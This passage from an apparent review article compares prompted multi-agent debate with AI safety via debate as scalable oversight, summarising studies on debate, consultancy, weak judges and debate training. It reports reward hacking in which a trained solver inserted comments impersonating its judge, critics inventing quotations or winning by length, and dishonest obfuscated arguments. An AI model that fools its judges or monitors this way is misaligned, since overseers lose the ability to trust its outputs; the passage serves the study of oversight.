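| Havranek and Irsova | A leading model against two multi-agent tools | Agents debate | Feedback on finished papers | The papers' authors | No, one tool used about thirty times the tokens | Worse by 0.66 and 0.57 rank points |
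| Liu and colleagues | One | Yes, with a third role in each debate | Whole research papers | A model | No | Better by 1.37 points out of 10 |
| Guo and colleagues | One | No, the critic is constructive | Research ideas | GPT-4o | No | Slightly better than self-critique on novelty, clearly better on feasibility |
| Zhang and colleagues | One in the main tests | Yes, in Liang and colleagues' method | Questions with known answers | Answer key | About equal calls for the debates, one for the single pass | No wins in 36 pairings for the opposed debaters |
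| Kim and colleagues | One | They arise within the model's reasoning | Mostly questions with known answers | Answer key, with a model to label the reasoning | Not applicable | No prompted debate tested |

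## Debate as a way to supervise models, and how the prompting technique differs

In AI safety research, "debate" usually means a way to supervise models, not a way to improve ideas. Training on people's judgements of a model's answers stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Methods that might still work then are called scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, in which two models argue in front of a human judge and training rewards the winner.

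This training is meant to make models honest. Most of the argument that it will do so does not apply to a prompted debate between two scientists, because it depends on things that the prompting technique lacks.

### The game proposed in 2018

The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
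4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

Training repeats the game many times and makes winning behaviour more likely. After training, developers can use the model's answer without any debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known neither fact but can now decide. If the first debater had switched to Hawaii after hearing "Bali", it would have lost, because switching admits that Bali is better than Alaska.

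Supervising models through debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis, and ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. A program given six random pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance, so much of the benefit came from holding the liar to one claim.

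### How a weak judge might settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues also compare debate with results from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. A judge working alone can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If one strong model supplies proofs, the judge can also settle questions whose proofs are quick to check. If two strong models challenge each other's steps, the judge can in theory settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time.

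Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall figure is wrong, either the two totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the debater splits it again, and after about 30 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add totals and check whether that one number is prime.

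This works because the opponent can always find the wrong half and always has an incentive to do so. Irving and colleagues say the comparison is only an analogy, because real models have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes.

### What the prompting technique leaves out

Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Having one model write both sides is therefore not an important difference between the prompting technique and debate as supervision.

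More importantly, a prompted debater has nothing to win. In the debate game, a debater who misses a lie is likely to lose, and this is the main reason to expect debaters to expose false claims. Prompting removes that reason, because neither a sceptic who misses a flaw nor an enthusiast who glosses over one loses anything.

The argument that debate favours honesty applies to the point training should reach, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. Prompting a debate doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps its existing tendencies, including any tendency to produce plausible but false statements.

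The roles also differ. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue, so no debater has to defend a falsehood, and one who opposes an answer takes a risk. A prompted sceptic doesn't take that risk, so its objections are weak evidence about the idea, although letting it write "none" helps.

A prompted debate produces a revised idea instead of a verdict. The enthusiast is supposed to change the idea in response to good objections, which would count as losing in a debate used for supervision. This makes sense for improving an idea, but it gives up the advantage of holding a debater to one claim. The moderator can't replace the judge because it is the same model as the debaters, so any supervision has to come from the person who reads the exchange.

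One part of the argument doesn't depend on rewards or training. A reader may be able to check a single objection easily even when the whole proposal is too hard to check. In the invented example about reworded questions, a reader who knows nothing about language models can open the problem statement and see that objection 6 was mistaken, and that nobody has yet compared rewording with simple repetition.

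Irving and colleagues also claim, more modestly, that constructing arguments for and against a position is a good way to think, and they suggest that models could simulate debates to strengthen their answers. This claim fits the prompting technique better, but it is about reasoning and gives no assurance of honesty.

### Debate and consultancy in 2024

Researchers usually measure whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In many versions, the judge can ask the consultant questions.

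Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, while human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks. But consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text. Someone reading a research idea usually has the whole text, so the relevant comparison is the one in which debate didn't clearly help.

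### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates in which the models chose their own positions. The tasks were coding problems and visual puzzles with checkable solutions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. Showing the judge only the solutions worked as well or better in nearly every case.

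The worst failures came when both debaters were wrong. With GPT-5-mini debating code and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge reached the right verdict in 11% of these cases, compared with 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to two confident debaters answering each other's objections, which makes it look as though one of them must be right.

A later paper by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), was more positive and used a design closer to the enthusiast and the sceptic. A proposer wrote one solution, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

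| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | Solution and first critique | Full consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
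| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. One of those gains, for gpt-oss on maths, disappears in the tougher comparison in the last column. The consultant's arguments had made the judge worse, and debate only brought it back to where it would have been with the solution alone. With the weakest Qwen pair on maths, a full debate was worse than no arguments.

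In their preprint *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic writes instead of summarising it. When gpt-oss judged code correctly, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases under consultancy but only 16–31% with a critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Replacing the critic with a second consultant brought no such gain on code.

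Even a judge that benefits may rely on the critic too much. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it gets right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly agreeing with the critic, though the questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which may explain part of the drop.

One commenter objected that this is not really adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree, and that it looks more like an elaborate way of grading answers. The team accepted the first point. That freedom makes the work more relevant to the prompting technique, where the sceptic can similarly write "none". The bigger limitation is that a program can check the answers to all the tasks, and Elasky and colleagues don't know whether the results apply to tasks such as designing experiments.

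### Selecting and training debaters

These experiments test debate without further training the models, although the 2018 proposal was about training. The research group Arcadia Alignment tried to study training more cheaply by selecting from a large pool of responses. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, which cost about $500 per question. The researchers then favoured the solutions that a weaker judge preferred and measured how often these were correct.

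On coding problems with no critic, favouring solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy, because the judge found some wrong solutions convincing. Adding a critic fixed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on code and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The gains on code and puzzles were larger than those from letting the proposer think for as long as a full debate, but on the proofs extra thinking worked better.

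This is the most encouraging of these results for people who use the prompting technique, because an ordinary prompted critic was enough. But the critic only helped to choose among 50 finished solutions, not to revise them. This is another reason to start with several ideas and use the sceptic's objections to help choose among them.

The critics in this experiment ran with reasoning turned off. They often listed several supposed flaws and then rejected them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. A sceptic should therefore be able to reason before it writes its objections.

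*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training debaters with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

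Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, the rate of this behaviour had reached about 90%. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, and eventually the solutions got worse. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and reached 77.3% with training directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

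However, the critic was not always honest. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions. The researchers prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only attacks, so these critics ended up behaving like those told to attack. In a concurrent project that the researchers cite, solutions also became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

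The two studies seem to disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found a prompted critic sufficient, while in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' preliminary runs an untrained critic was no better than none. This is probably because reinforcement learning gives the solver many chances to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while picking the best of ten or twenty solutions does not. A prompted enthusiast never gets that training, so it won't learn to exploit the sceptic's weaknesses or to avoid errors the sceptic would catch.

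### People as judges

Someone reading a prompted debate is closer to a human judge than to a model judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know about, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a true claim and a false one.

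Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group was significant, but its final score is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The two groups finished only nine points apart, which could easily be chance with about 90 people in one and 80 in the other. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant.

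People's confidence helped predict whether they were right. After reading a debate, they were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

Style can mislead people as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strategically placed first impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers kept only versions that influenced at least one model judge, so ordinary writing may have a smaller effect. Still, an enthusiast's reply could easily be long and full of jargon even if nobody meant to mislead.

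### What a reader can infer from a transcript

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a judge in consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A prompted debate also shows the person objections, but this changes their position less than it seems to, because the same model writes both the objections and the replies and gains nothing by exposing a flaw.

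An objection that the reader can check is the most useful part of the transcript for someone who can't judge the whole idea. If the sceptic writes that a proposal has no control group, and it has none, the weakness is real no matter who pointed it out. If only an experiment could settle an objection, the reader has learned what to test but not whether the idea is wrong. A convincing rebuttal deserves little weight until someone has checked its facts. Which scientist won is also a poor guide to the idea's quality, because both may have missed the main problem.

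A lack of objections from the sceptic is even weaker evidence, because the two roles share many errors and a sceptic may stop objecting just to agree. In the training experiment, the critic often conceded early on but rarely did so later, after losing rewards for conceding. How often a critic approves therefore depends partly on its incentives. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections to right ones.

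A simple calculation shows how little silence may mean. Let f be the share of ideas with a serious flaw, d the chance that the sceptic reports a serious flaw when there is one, and a the chance that it reports one when there is none. If the sceptic reports nothing, the chance that the idea is flawed is

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

Suppose that half of all ideas have a serious flaw and that the sceptic objects to 20% of sound ones. If it catches 30% of serious flaws, an idea it doesn't object to still has a 47% chance of having one. If it catches 90%, that chance falls to 11%. The 30% catch rate may be closer to reality, since the same-model reviewers in Song's experiment missed more than 70% of planted errors. Asking the same sceptic again adds little, because it will probably miss the same flaws.

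A user can estimate d by repeating the earlier test for invented objections with ten published studies, after removing something essential from each, such as the control group. The share of these gaps that the sceptic reports is a rough estimate of d. It is probably too high, because a missing control group is easier to notice than a false assumption.

Even a critic with every reason to look for flaws would miss some. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent can't efficiently refute. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, and splits this into thousands of smaller claims, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. If the number is the product of two large primes, one of these claims is false. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but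 nobody knows a quick way to find its factors, so the opponent can't say which claim is wrong, and the debater may not know either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a partial solution in which the second debater estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. This protocol is theoretical and designed for trained debaters. A research proposal also has no equivalent of the quick test for primes. A long argument can be wrong even when every step looks reasonable, and a sceptic who raises no objections may have been unable to find the faulty step.
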